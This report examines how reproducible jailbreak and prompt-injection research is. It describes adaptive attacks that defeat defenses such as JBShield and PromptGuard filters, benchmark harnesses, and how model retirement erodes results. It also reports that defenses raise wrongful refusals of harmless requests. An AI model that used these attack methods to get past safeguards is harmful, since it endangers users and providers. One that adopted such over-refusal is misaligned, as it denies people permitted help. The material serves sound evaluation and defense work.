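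Most of the rise on Qwen came from the attacker having more tries. In a separate test of 100 requests, an attacker that never saw the model's replies beat the layered defense on 41, compared with 48 for one that did. The difference could be due to chance. A defense can therefore lose much of its apparent strength to repeated attempts, even when the attacker can't learn from the model's replies.

### A zero that nobody could check

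JBShield is a defense that reads a model's internal activity for signs of a harmful request and signs of a jailbreak. Its developers tested it against an adaptive attack and reported that the attack succeeded 0% of the time on Llama-3-8B. In *Revisiting JBShield*, Derya and Sunar (2026) found that the original paper doesn't describe the attack in enough detail to repeat it, and that no code for the attack was public.

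They built their own attack instead, designed for an attacker with full access to the model and the defense. It succeeded up to 53.4% of the time against JBShield's detector and up to 30.7% against the part that corrects the model's internal activity. The 53.4% figure excludes requests for which the search produced no candidate prompt. With those included, the attack succeeded on 47 of 100 requests.

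One of their failed attempts, a version aimed only at the model's refusals, never got much above 6% because the detector caught nearly everything it produced. A group that stopped there could have truthfully reported that JBShield resisted an adaptive attack. The value of an adaptive test therefore depends on how strong the attack is, and readers can't judge that if the paper barely describes the attack.

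Derya and Sunar also propose a replacement defense, against which their best attack succeeded 7% of the time. That result calls for the same caution as JBShield's 0%, because they designed both the defense and the attack on it.

### Moving a defense to another model

Wei and colleagues tested three defenses on ten models with four attacks, using 500 prompts per attack. Goal prioritization adds a safety instruction to the prompt, and Llama Guard acts as a filter. SmoothLLM sends the target model several altered copies of the prompt, on the theory that small changes will break a carefully built attack.

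Their results for three successive versions of Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model separate the effect of the model from the ceiling on measured gains. Two automated attacks, GPTFuzz and ReNeLLM, succeeded at least 81% of the time on every undefended version, so each defense had plenty of room to lower the success rate.

| Defense | GPTFuzz on v0.1, v0.2 and v0.3 | ReNeLLM on v0.1, v0.2 and v0.3 |
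|---|---|---|
| None | 88%, 91%, 97% | 81%, 89%, 87% |
| Goal prioritization | 47%, 17%, 37% | 71%, 69%, 82% |
| Llama Guard | 35%, 32%, 29% | 45%, 56%, 45% |
| SmoothLLM | 50%, 77%, 74% | 38%, 58%, 57% |

Goal prioritization gained 41 points against GPTFuzz on the first version, 74 on the second and 60 on the third. With 500 prompts, those differences are too large to be due to chance. The gains probably varied because an added instruction works only as well as the model follows it. Llama Guard's gains varied less, perhaps because it classifies the text independently of the model.

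The type of attack mattered as much as the model. On the third Mistral version, goal prioritization cut GPTFuzz's success rate by 60 percentage points but ReNeLLM's by only 5. Wei and colleagues' figures show three increases in attack success, all with SmoothLLM, although they write that all the defenses reduced it. The largest increase was on the smallest Llama 2 model, where GPTFuzz's success rate rose from 16% to 27%.

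*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) also found that the effect of paraphrasing prompts as a defense varied widely between models. It used only 20 prompts per model, so it adds little to Wei and colleagues' evidence. Either study supports its advice to test each defense on the model it will protect.

A defense optimized on one model won't necessarily work as well on a new model from the same company. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* applied defenses optimized on some models to 51 others. The defenses transferred best between models that behaved alike, and choosing a source model by its behavior worked better than choosing one from the same provider. Choosing by behavior had only a small advantage over choosing at random, 3.8% with a keyword judge and 1.4% with a language-model judge.

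The most encouraging evidence comes from Luo and Han, who tested 15 defenses alone and in combination. They selected three combinations using Vicuna and GPT-3.5, then tested them on two newer models, using mostly different requests. The table gives the average relative reduction in ASR across five attacks.

| Combination | Vicuna and GPT-3.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
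| Two input guards, a safety reminder, three output guards | 97.4% | 100% | 96.3% |
| Two input guards, two output guards | 94.6% | 92.3% | 96.1% |
| Two input guards | 86.7% | 90.4% | 84.8% |

These gains carried over far better than those from goal prioritization in Wei and colleagues' study. All three combinations rely mainly on separate guard models, which work whether or not the target model follows an instruction. On the older models, the safety reminder alone cut attack success by only 18%.

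Luo and Han's results are less informative about new attacks. They picked their five attacks for success against undefended models and acknowledge that this could miss attacks aimed at a particular defense. All three combinations include a PromptGuard filter, a type of filter that Nasr and colleagues got past more than 90% of the time with adapted injections. Luo and Han also left out the strongest commercial models, because attacks on them rarely worked even without an added defense. It is unknown whether the combinations would protect those models any further.

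### Overtaken by events, or never properly tested

A defense's measured gain can shrink because a new attack breaks it after it withstood the best attacks of its day, or because it was never properly tested against existing attacks that would have broken it.

Most of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke seem to belong in the second group. The team says it broke them by carefully adapting existing ideas, without inventing a fundamentally new attack. That classification is somewhat uncertain because the automated search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which didn't exist when Spotlighting came out in 2024. But people could have attacked Spotlighting then, and human participants in the competition produced 265 successful attacks on it.

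JBShield probably belongs there too. Its developers started from GCG, as did Derya and Sunar, so they could probably have run a stronger test. Without a proper description of the first attack, nobody can tell whether it had the wrong objective, too small a budget or some other fault.

A defense can fail even after its developers have tested it with adaptive attacks. Ma and colleagues note that researchers broke 13 such defenses in image recognition.

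Even well-tested defenses will be overtaken as attackers improve. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust of the models tested against prompt injection. It resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker could send 150 queries, but only 66% at the largest budget. The defending models also resisted fewer attacks when the attacker was stronger. Researchers need to rerun the older attack to tell whether a defense has been overtaken or was poorly tested to begin with, but the paper reports that earlier adaptive attacks were hard to compare with because they lacked reproducible implementations.

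### What a breakable defense is worth

Defenders can reply that a defense doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. If it makes attacks slower or more expensive, some attackers will give up, and the company has more time to notice the rest. Bayoumi and colleagues designed their layered defense to make attacks more expensive, and don't claim it prevents them.

*The Attacker Moves Second* doesn't refute this. Nasr and colleagues deliberately set aside how hard each defense is to break. They recommend filters as a limited part of a larger system because filters stop unsophisticated attackers, but they object to calling a defense secure if a cluster of computers can beat it in a day.

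Some defenses do make attacks harder. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest defenses that relied on the model's own behavior lasted 247 to 277 rounds of attack before they failed. They would have appeared unbroken in a test that stopped at 200 rounds. An output filter leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Derya and Sunar's best attack on their replacement for JBShield rarely worked and needed 13 times as much computation.

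How much work an attacker has to do depends on whether a successful prompt can be reused. Bayoumi and colleagues took attacks that had beaten defended versions of Qwen and tried each once on Llama with the same defense, and only 7% worked. An attacker who switches models may therefore have to find new prompts, but a prompt that works on a hosted model can be reused there until the company blocks it.

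Defenses can also make models refuse harmless requests from ordinary users. The layered defense raised Llama's refusal rate on harmless but suspicious-looking requests from 8.0% to 25.6%. On Qwen, the self-reminder reduced adaptive attack success by 11.7 points for each additional percentage point of wrongful refusals, while the layered defense reduced it by only 2.9 points.

A paper that claimed a 0% attack success rate and measured nothing else hasn't shown that its defense makes attacks harder. To show that, researchers have to report how many tries or how much computation the same attacker needed with and without the defense.

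## Exact versions, saved outputs and archived weights

Researchers can keep a jailbreak result checkable by naming the exact version of each model, saving the models' answers, and using models whose weights they can archive. Each practice deals with different causes of decay.

| Cause of decay | Exact version named | Answers saved | Weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alias moves to another snapshot | prevents it | can reveal it | prevents it |
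| Provider changes filters or serving software | no help | can reveal it | prevents it, if the software is kept too |
| Provider shuts down the target | lets readers find out | old answers survive | prevents it |
| Judge changes or shuts down | reveals it, if the judge's version is named | a new judge can rescore | prevents it, if the judge is open-weight |
| First test was too weak | no help | can reveal bad verdicts, but not a weak attack | allows a stronger test |

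Saved answers reveal a change in the target only if someone sends the same prompts again and compares the results. None of these practices shows how well an attack would work on a model released later.

### What to record about each model

Dong and colleagues found 56,359 mentions of closed models in ACL papers, but only 7,909 (14%) included an exact snapshot. In 3,625 papers, the authors called a model just "ChatGPT", a product that has run on many models. Even "GPT-4" is too vague for jailbreak research, since it could mean either of the 2023 snapshots that responded very differently to the AIM template.

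The 14% figure is for language research in general, and the figure for jailbreak papers may differ. The share of versions that readers could trace is probably higher, because an alias and an access date are often enough to identify the snapshot.

Dong and colleagues propose a checklist that authors fill in once for each model they use. It covers the model's exact name and version, its role in the study, the date of access, the prompts, the sampling settings, and the number of runs and the variation between them. For a hosted model, authors add the access platform, whether the provider has scheduled the model's retirement, how readers could check the work after that, and the usage and cost. For a model they run themselves, they add the hardware and the exact software set-up. Dong and colleagues found no counterpart to the two retirement items in four existing reporting standards.

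The plan for when the model is no longer available is the weakest item. Authors can release the model's outputs or name an open-weight substitute and report a baseline for it, but they can also just state that exact replication will be impossible, which is honest but preserves nothing. A substitute doesn't help much either if the original claim was about how easily one particular model can be jailbroken.

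The cost item could put poorer research groups at a disadvantage, so Dong and colleagues warn reviewers not to use spending as a reason to accept or reject a paper. In jailbreak research, the number of calls is also part of the result, because it measures the effort the attack took.

The next table fills in the checklist for a hypothetical experiment with a role-play template. The last three rows are additions, since the checklist doesn't cover filters, the origin of the attack or the rule for success. Only the model names and the retirement date are real.

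| Item | Target | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Name and version | claude-haiku-4-5-20251001 | Llama-3-70B-Instruct |
| Role | model under attack | decides whether an answer gives harmful help |
| Date of access | December 1, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Prompts | no system prompt; template and 100 requests available to researchers who apply | full instructions published |
| Sampling settings | temperature 0, at most 2,000 tokens | temperature 0, at most 10 tokens |
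| Runs | three, with 38, 40 and 43 successes | one verdict per answer |
| Platform, or software set-up | Anthropic's API, version 2023-06-01; no tools or memory | local copy; file revision, 16-bit precision and software versions listed |
| Retirement status | active; earliest retirement October 15, 2026 | not applicable |
| Plan for afterward | all 300 answers and verdicts saved | copy of the weights saved |
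| Usage and cost | 300 calls, about $1 | four GPUs for one hour |
| Filters | none added; provider's own unknown | none |
| Origin of the attack | static template, chosen from five tried on an older model | not applicable |
| Rule for success | one try per request, and the answer must be usable | not applicable |

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives October 15, 2026 as the earliest retirement date for this target. That date had passed when the hypothetical group ran its test, so Anthropic could retire the model at any time with 60 days' notice. A group that checks this date before testing can choose another target or save more answers.

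The API version matters because Anthropic removed the temperature setting from version 2026-10-21 for every model. A second group that copied these settings but used the newest API version would get an error. The platform matters too, since Anthropic's API rejects a custom temperature for Claude Opus 4.7, while OpenRouter drops the setting and runs the request.

### An audit that depended on saved outputs

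The best-documented case for saving outputs comes from outside jailbreak research. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) tested how consistently language models identify the structure of a prompt when they receive it several times. The tests ran from May 30 to June 11, 2026, on open-weight models served by one commercial host. By August 17, the host had retired 10 of the 15 models named in the study, including four of the eight in its main table.

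Sarkar had saved 293 raw outputs, enough to redo several of the analyses without querying any model. In one of these, Sarkar found that a model's results settled after a few runs in 80 of 98 cases if the tolerance was 5% of the average, but in 50 of 98 under the fixed tolerance that the code actually used. Sarkar also compared the saved outputs with known correct answers and found that the most consistent models weren't always the most accurate.

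Sarkar started saving raw outputs partway through the study, so the archive has none for one of the eight main models. An earlier version of the study had reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. Sarkar withdrew that claim after finding that the test software stopped waiting for an answer after 60 seconds. The time limit most likely explains why the models seemed inaccessible, but Sarkar couldn't confirm this because the host had retired the original models by then.

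A jailbreak judge may score an empty or cut-off answer as a refusal. When Sarkar limited 11 current models to 1,500 output tokens, eight failed to return a valid answer, and all eight succeeded with a limit of 8,000. JailbreakBench's default limit, set in 2024, is 150 tokens. A newer model that reasons at length before answering could use up that limit and show a 0% attack success rate without refusing anything. Saving error messages and the reason each answer ended would let later readers catch this error.

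### Stored jailbreaks and their answers

Jailbreak papers often leave out the prompts that worked, and some websites that collected jailbreaks have gone offline. Chao and colleagues built JailbreakBench partly to fill this gap. For each request, its archive holds the attack prompt, the model's answer, the judge's verdict, the attack's settings and the number of queries. One entry records that PAIR used 30 queries on a phishing request and needed 5 to succeed, so a later reader can tell that it would have failed with a limit of three.

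The archive covers attacks on Vicuna, Llama 2 and two OpenAI snapshots, both of which reached their shutdown dates in 2026. Anyone can still run Vicuna and Llama 2 because their weights are open. The stored answers are now the main public evidence behind the published success rates for the OpenAI snapshots, and researchers can still rescore those answers with a new judge.

Rescoring saved answers has limits. The models stop at 150 tokens by default, or about 110 words, so a judge that requires complete instructions may reject an answer that was cut off before giving them. The archive also keeps only one answer per request, while a search such as PAIR may have produced dozens. If a stricter judge rejects the stored answer, one of the discarded answers might have passed, or the search might have continued and found a better prompt. The rescored success rate is therefore likely to be too low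 for attacks that search.

AIMS, a research lab at Stanford University, keeps its own copy of the answers that Chao and colleagues released. The copy has 2,001 items and covers five jailbreak methods and ten tested systems. The lab stores the primary judge's decisions separately from any older ones, so users are less likely to mistake a change of judge for a change in the model. The copy contains only final outputs, so users can't recover the missing tries from it.

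The copy is in AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, which holds 92.1 million individual responses from 270 benchmarks. Another jailbreak collection in the bank, AIMS's *MHJ (Multi-turn Human Jailbreaks)*, has results for eight models on 23 harmful goals and lists at least some of the models under dated snapshot names. Each answer has one label for whether it is a refusal, a partial jailbreak or a full jailbreak, and another for whether the model understood the question. The second label helps distinguish a model that resisted an attack from one too weak to follow it.

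Stored answers can't show how a new model would respond, or how the old model would have handled an attack invented after it was shut down. Anyone using the archive also has to trust the original researchers' record of which model produced the answers.

### Publishing harmful material

An archive of successful jailbreaks is also a collection of working attacks and harmful answers. Chao and colleagues say they published theirs because most attack code was already public, search engines could find most of the information, and companies could train their models on the prompts.

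The first two arguments were stronger in 2024 than they are now. A current model's answer about a biological weapon or a software exploit may well go beyond what a search engine returns. The third argument still holds, but such training also makes the archived prompts go out of date sooner.

Archivists can restrict part of the material instead. AIMS's *h4rm3l*, a jailbreak data set whose creators control access, stores an identifier for each question and leaves the text with the original source. For a jailbreak paper, researchers could publish the verdicts, settings and query counts, and give the prompts and answers only to people who apply. Outsiders could then recalculate the success rate right away but would need permission to check the judge's verdicts. They would also depend on someone to keep answering applications for years.

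Whoever holds the archive should keep it outside the provider's systems. OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation tools and its stored, reusable prompts for shutdown on November 30, 2026. A group that kept its only copy of a system prompt or grader there would have to move it by then.

### What downloaded weights fix

The retired models Sarkar describes were open-weight, so people can still run copies of them. Sarkar writes that nobody can query the models anymore, but that is true only of the host's versions. People can't recover the host's exact software and precision, and Sarkar could never verify which weights the host had served.

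The parameters in a downloaded copy of a model don't change, but readers need to know which copy to download. In Dong and colleagues' sample, 19% of the mentions of open-weight models gave no parameter count, so readers might not be able to tell a small version from a large one. Developers can also update the files under the same model name, so the checklist includes the exact revision.

Several other things can still change a downloaded model's answers:

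- *Precision.* Storing the weights in fewer bits can greatly lower the refusal rate, as it did for some of Kadadekar's small models.
- *Inference software.* Different programs, or different versions of one program, can compute slightly different probabilities from the same weights.
- *The chat template.* This is the hidden formatting that marks where the user's message starts and ends. A model may refuse less reliably if the formatting doesn't match its training.
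- *The system prompt and sampling settings.* Chao and colleagues supply standard system prompts and templates because results vary widely without them.

Recording the exact setup takes little space. Dong and colleagues used an open-weight model to extract model names from papers, and reported its revision code, 16-bit precision and the version numbers of two software packages. A group studying jailbreaks would also need to save the chat template and any filter.

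### Whether open-weight results apply to commercial systems

An attack's success rate on an archived model is a poor guide to its success rate on a commercial one. Chao and colleagues measured these rates with a single judge:

| Attack | Vicuna | Llama 2 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 90% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG | 80% | 3% | 47% | 4% |
| PAIR | 69% | 0% | 71% | 34% |
| Template with random search | 89% | 90% | 93% | 78% |

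Vicuna's rates were close to GPT-3.5's for PAIR and random search, but far higher for AIM. Llama 2's rates were a better guide to GPT-4's for AIM and GCG, but testing PAIR only on Llama 2 would have missed an attack that worked on a third of requests to GPT-4. The two open-weight models differed from each other as much as from the commercial ones, so no single correction could convert open-weight rates to commercial ones.

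Filters widen the gap between archived open models and the systems companies deploy, because companies don't release most of their own filters and a filter can greatly change an attack's success rate. When Chao and colleagues added Erase-and-Check, a defense that screens shortened copies of a prompt with the filter Llama Guard, the random-search attack's success rate fell from 90% to 25% on Llama 2 and from 78% to 10% on GPT-4. They reused prompts found on the undefended models, so an attack aimed at the defense might do better. Researchers can preserve a complete defended system by archiving an open filter with an open model. They could then test claims about this type of defense, but the archived filter may behave quite differently from a company's own.

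Size is another difference. In the ACL papers, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made up 44% of the mentions of open-weight models of known size. Archived weights are therefore best for comparing attacks, judges and defenses under fixed conditions, or for retesting a claim about the archived model itself.

### Weights that only the provider has

In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model, and of models with significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists (Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*). One of its reasons was that retiring models limits research into them. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went further than anything he had seen from other AI labs, but that practical ways to preserve access still needed work.

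Preserving the weights prevents permanent loss but doesn't let outsiders test the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, was one of the three main commercial targets in He and Li's attack paper. Anthropic retired the model on November 30, 2026, the month the paper appeared, so requests to it through Anthropic's API now fail. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for Claude models on their platforms, so some researchers may have access a little longer.

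Anthropic has made one exception, for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026 but kept available to paying users of its chat product and, by request, through the API (Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). The company says it intends to grant API access liberally, but it hasn't committed to doing the same for other models. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and its deprecation policy contains no promise to preserve weights.

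These differences decide how much of an old data set researchers can still check. The eight models in the MHJ data now fall into four groups:

| Models | Can outsiders test them through the developer? |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B and 70B | yes, with downloaded weights |
| Claude 3 Opus | by request |
| Claude 3 Sonnet and Haiku | no, though Anthropic has promised to keep the weights |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o snapshots | not through the standard API |

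The main obstacle to wider access is cost. Storage is cheap, since a model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and fits on an ordinary disk. Keeping the model available is much more expensive because the provider has to reserve hardware for it. Anthropic says the cost and complexity grow roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves. A company could reduce the cost by reopening each old model for a few weeks a year, or by running outside researchers' tests itself. Anthropic says it hopes to make past models publicly available again but gives no date.

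Old models can also be easier to misuse. A company could reduce that risk by putting its current filters in front of an old model, but then a jailbreak rerun would measure the new filters as well as the old weights. A fair rerun needs either the original filters or none, and companies have good reason to limit such access to researchers they have vetted. Dong and colleagues note that only large corporations currently get access to unfiltered models. Researchers don't need permission to use open weights, but the developer can't withdraw them if someone finds a dangerous use.

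Reopening a model might not restore the old test conditions either. Anthropic's promise covers the weights but doesn't mention filters, serving software or API settings. Researchers would still need saved answers from the original test to check whether the reopened model behaves as it used to.

### Whether these practices raise reproduction rates

No published study seems to have compared reproduction rates between papers that follow these practices and papers that don't. Dong and colleagues cite earlier research to argue that checklists can change what authors report, but they haven't tested their own checklist. They judge that ACL's existing checklist already partly covers a model's name and version, yet 86% of closed-model mentions still lack an exact snapshot. That is weak evidence against relying on a checklist alone, because the sample includes papers that predate ACL's checklist and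 papers from workshops that may not use it.

Sarkar's audit shows that saved outputs can rescue an analysis, but it is a single case, and the original author did the checking. Other researchers were using JailbreakBench's stored attacks within two months of its release, which shows demand for them but not that more results held up.

Exact model versions would have removed the guesswork from most of Angermeir and colleagues' reruns of software-engineering studies. But they wouldn't have helped with the many papers whose code and data were missing or badly incomplete.

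A conference could test whether the checklist and saved outputs improve reproducibility by requiring both from a random half of its accepted papers. A year later, it could pay outside teams to rerun a sample from each half. Just comparing papers that share their outputs with papers that don't would be misleading, since careful researchers are probably more likely both to share outputs and to get reproducible results. If the practices raised the reproduction rate from 10% to 25%, the teams would need to rerun about 100 papers from each half for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

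## Shared test harnesses and maintained benchmarks

Two groups that each write their own code for the same attack can get different results, even if they record exact model versions and save the answers. One program might retry after an error, cut answers off earlier or format the prompt differently, and any of these can change the success rate. A shared harness gives both groups the same code. The developers of a maintained benchmark also rerun its tests on new models and add new attacks.

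### What a harness can hold fixed

HarmBench, which supplied the requests or the classifier for many of the studies above, is also a test harness. Maple and colleagues describe it as a standard framework for comparing automated attacks, models' refusals and the classifiers that score answers. JailbreakBench similarly fixes its requests, settings and judge, and adds an archive of attacks.

| Part of the test | What everyone can share | What can still differ |
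|---|---|---|
| Requests | one list | developers may have trained a model on it |
| Attack | one version of the code | the number of tries, if each attack keeps its own |
| Sampling | one set of settings | whether the endpoint obeys them |
| Judge | one model and set of instructions | a hosted judge can change or shut down |
| Logs | one format for prompts, answers, verdicts and costs | nothing, once saved |
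| Open-weight target | one set of files and software | little, if each group runs the model itself |
| Commercial target | one model name | weights, filters and serving software |

The last row describes the main limit. A harness can send the same prompt to the same model name every month, but the provider decides which model responds. Researchers have a similar problem when they rent open-weight models from a host. Maple and colleagues chose ten such models for the MLCommons benchmark but lost two before finishing because the host, Together AI, changed which models it offered.

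Filters also make it hard to test commercial and open-weight models the same way. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that tests commercial models through their developers' own endpoints and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. These are the conditions a determined attacker would face. But if the commercial models score better, readers can't tell from the scores alone whether the models or their filters are responsible.

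### Rerunning 30 published attacks

Engineers have usually added attacks to a harness by hand, which can take weeks or months after a paper appears. Fang and colleagues built Jailbreak Foundry to give this work to AI agents:

1. A planning agent reads the paper and any code released with it, then writes a detailed specification of the attack.
2. A coding agent turns the specification into a module for the harness.
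3. An auditing agent compares the module with the specification line by line and returns any faults to the coding agent, for a limited number of rounds.
4. The harness runs the attack with the paper's requests, target, settings and judge, as far as possible.
5. If the new success rate is more than 10 percentage points below the published one, another agent looks for the cause and repairs the code once. The system keeps the repair only if the success rate is at least as high as before.

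Writing and checking a module took 28 minutes on average. The team reran 30 attacks this way, with one target model for each.

| Comparison with the published success rates | Result |
|---|---|
| Average gap | +0.26 points |
| Average size of the gap, ignoring direction | 5.7 points |
| Largest fall | 16 points, from 72% to 56% |
| Largest rise | 20 points, from 68% to 88% |
| Attacks within 10 points of the published rate | 24 of 30 |

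Three of the differences printed in the paper don't match the rates beside them. Correcting them raises the average size of the gap to 5.9 points, which changes nothing important.

These gaps are small for jailbreak tests. The published rates average 84%, and chance alone would make two independent samples of 50 requests with that true rate differ by almost 6 points on average. If luck or faulty code had produced most of the published rates, the reruns should have come out far lower. The small gaps suggest that many published numbers hold when researchers restore the original conditions, and that much of what looks like decay comes from changes in those conditions.

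### How much the close match proves

The choice of papers favored successful reproduction. Fang and colleagues considered only papers that used AdvBench or JailbreakBench requests, and took one setting from each paper's main table. They had working code from the original researchers for 22 of the 30 attacks. Far fewer of the software-engineering studies that Angermeir and colleagues examined came with complete materials. Fang and colleagues also don't report how many attacks their agents tried and failed to build, so 24 of 30 isn't a reproduction rate for jailbreak papers in general.

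On five attacks, the agents reached an average success rate of 86.3% when they could read the original code and 66.5% when they had only the paper, compared with a published average of 77.0%. For GTA, a multi-turn attack, the code added almost 49 percentage points. A group working from the paper alone could have concluded that GTA's published 100% was greatly exaggerated, when the group's own version was missing details that the paper left out.

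A rerun can also fail because of the agents that rebuild the attack. When the team replaced the planning agent's model, Gemini 3 Pro, with Kimi K2.5, GTA's success rate fell from 100% to 46%. Removing the planning agent lowered it only to 94%. A harness that uses agents to rebuild attacks therefore also needs to record the version of the model that read the paper.

The repair step pushed the average gap upward because it applied only to low results. Six attacks went through it, and their average gap narrowed from −16.2 to −7.6 points. This raised the average across all 30 attacks by about 1.7 points. Without repairs, that average would have been about −1.5, which is still close to zero. But four attacks came out more than 10 points too high, and no agent investigated why.

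A reproduction that scores higher than the original result also fails to match it. Fang and colleagues attribute the 20-point rise for SATA-MLM, an attack that disguises part of the request, partly to stronger retries in their version. They therefore tested a somewhat better attack than the one originally published.

The near-zero average also combines two opposite trends. The 15 attacks with published rates of 90% or more lost 3.2 points on average, and the other 15 gained 3.7. A rate near 100% has little room to rise, and the luckiest published results tend to fall when someone repeats them. Improvements like the one to SATA-MLM may explain part of the gains. Inflated results and improved attacks can therefore cancel out in the average, so the 5.7-point figure better summarizes how well the published rates held up.

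The reruns matched some of the original settings only roughly. The results table lists the target models by family name, such as GPT-4 or GPT-4o, without a dated snapshot. Three of the original papers used people to judge the answers, while the reruns used GPT-4o. The percentages were still nearly the same, which is somewhat reassuring, but errors in opposite directions could have offset each other.

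All 30 reruns depended on commercial models that were still available. Nineteen used GPT-4o, nine used GPT-4, one used GPT-4.1 and one used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All of these models will have reached their retirement dates by mid-January 2027. After that, the agents and the harness will still work, but nobody will be able to repeat any of the 30 matched tests (step 4) on the original models through the developers' standard APIs.

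The reruns therefore support only the claim that another group can usually get within 10 points of an attack's published success rate if the attack is well documented and its target is still available.

### The same attacks on ten models

Fang and colleagues then ran all 30 attacks on ten models, using AdvBench requests and GPT-4o as the only judge, so nearly everything except the target model stayed the same. The average success rate was 78.8% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 74.5% on GPT-4o, but 29.5% on the newer GPT-5.1 and 9.1% on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model.

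The drop from 74.5% to 29.5% is much larger than the typical gap in the matched reruns, so imperfect copies of the attacks are unlikely to explain it. The target model probably accounts for most of the drop. GPT-4o might make different errors when it judges GPT-5.1's answers, but those errors would have to be very large to produce a 45-point difference.

Success rates for individual attacks differ widely from the averages. Six attacks, including TAP and DeepInception, never worked on GPT-5.1, while one that combines two tasks in a single prompt succeeded on 94% of requests. Fifteen attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, but another succeeded on 82% of requests. A benchmark with only five attacks could have made either model look almost perfectly safe or highly vulnerable, depending on which five it included.

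The most effective type of attack also changed with the target. On GPT-4, attacks that adapt to the target's answers had an average success rate of 71.5%, compared with 45.0% for attacks that try many random variations. On GPT-5.1 the order reversed, with averages of 26.8% and 50.9%. Researchers who tested GPT-5.1 with only the type that worked best on GPT-4 would have underestimated how easily it could be jailbroken.

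The grid is less useful for ranking attacks because each ran with the number of tries used in its own paper. PAIR and GTA used far more text per request than several attacks with competitive success rates. Giving every attack the same budget would make the ranking fairer, but some attacks would no longer run as designed.

Many of the ten targets are old, including Llama 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The newest commercial target, GPT-5.1, is well behind GPT-6.2 Astra. The grid can still show how much results depend on the target, but not how well these attacks work on current commercial models.

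### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that develops shared AI benchmarks, published version 1.0 of its jailbreak benchmark in October 2026. Maple and colleagues sent eight open-weight models 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 types of harm, first as plain requests and then inside jailbreaks. The results cover 11 attacks, because the team dropped a twelfth after finding that the judge couldn't handle the answers it produced.

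| Type of harm | Unsafe answers to plain requests | Unsafe answers under attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | +15.11 points |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | +14.20 points |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 points |
| All 11 types | 11.08% | 18.65% | +7.57 points |

Under attack, the models gave unsafe answers about violent crimes and sexual content at almost the same rate. The jailbreaks account for nearly all of the unsafe answers about violent crimes, but for sexual content the models gave slightly more unsafe answers without any attack.

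The three smaller models became about 21 points less safe under attack on average. Since the average for all eight was 7.57 points, the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Three of those, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to plain requests. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell whether these three recognized the jailbreaks, failed to understand the altered requests, or gave answers that the judge misclassified.

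The split by size depends partly on the cutoff the team chose. The stated limit for the smaller group is 31 billion parameters, but Gemma 4 31B is in the larger group. Moving it to the smaller group would lower that group's average from about 21 points to less than 16.

Maple and colleagues couldn't reproduce some of the published attack success rates. They point to differing definitions of success, different judges, and models that are newer than those in the original papers or unlike them. This doesn't conflict with the close matches from Jailbreak Foundry, because Fang and colleagues tested attacks on the original target models, while Maple's team used a new set. An attack can reproduce well under its original conditions and still do much worse on other models.

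The MLCommons team also tried to give each attack a good chance by testing several configurations on three models, with about 15 separate requests, and keeping the most successful. One of the three, a small Qwen model, later turned out to be among the eight under test, and had also been used to help write the prompts for one attack. Maple and colleagues disclose the mistake and warn that it may make this model look more vulnerable than it is.

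The judge is a more serious weakness. It missed 16.4% of the answers that people had labeled unsafe and flagged 37.9% of those they had labeled safe. Maple and colleagues say this is above their target. Nine people labeled the first 40 answers and mostly agreed on which were unsafe, but only one person labeled each of the remaining 819.

Those error rates can't apply unchanged to the benchmark's own answers. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe answers would flag that share even if every answer were safe, yet it flagged only 18.65% of answers under attack. The labeled answers were probably harder to judge than those in the benchmark. The judge's error rate in the main test is therefore unknown, and so is how much it differed between plain and attacked answers. If the judge wrongly flagged safe answers about 8 points more often under attack, that alone would produce the 7.57-point change.

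Maple and colleagues advise against treating the unsafe rates as precise, but they consider the judge stable enough for broad grades. They grade each model relative to a reference model, which removes errors that scale every model's unsafe rate by the same factor. This comparison can't remove errors that depend on the style or length of a model's answers, and those errors are common in jailbreak judging.

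### Open and secret tests

The MLCommons team publishes its scoring rules, error rates and overall results. It withholds the names of the attacks, the finished prompts, the code, and the models and instructions that make up the judge. Approved auditors and researchers can ask to see this material. The team gives several reasons for the secrecy:

- Attackers could reuse the prompts, and nobody can patch an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.
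- Developers could train on the prompts and raise their scores without making their models safer in general.
- Developers could also tune their models' answers to the judge if they knew how it worked.
- Nobody can take the material back after publishing it.

Maple and colleagues also cite a study of benchmark risks that found most public benchmarks don't stay useful for long. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is a public record of safety tests, but its test items are private so that they stay out of training data.

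Secrecy makes it harder to find mistakes. Nguyen and colleagues could read the answers, which let them discover that many supposed successes were just translated requests. Outsiders have to trust the MLCommons benchmark team to find problems such as the overlap with the Qwen model. The benchmark's outside checks so far include one member organization's review of the attack code.

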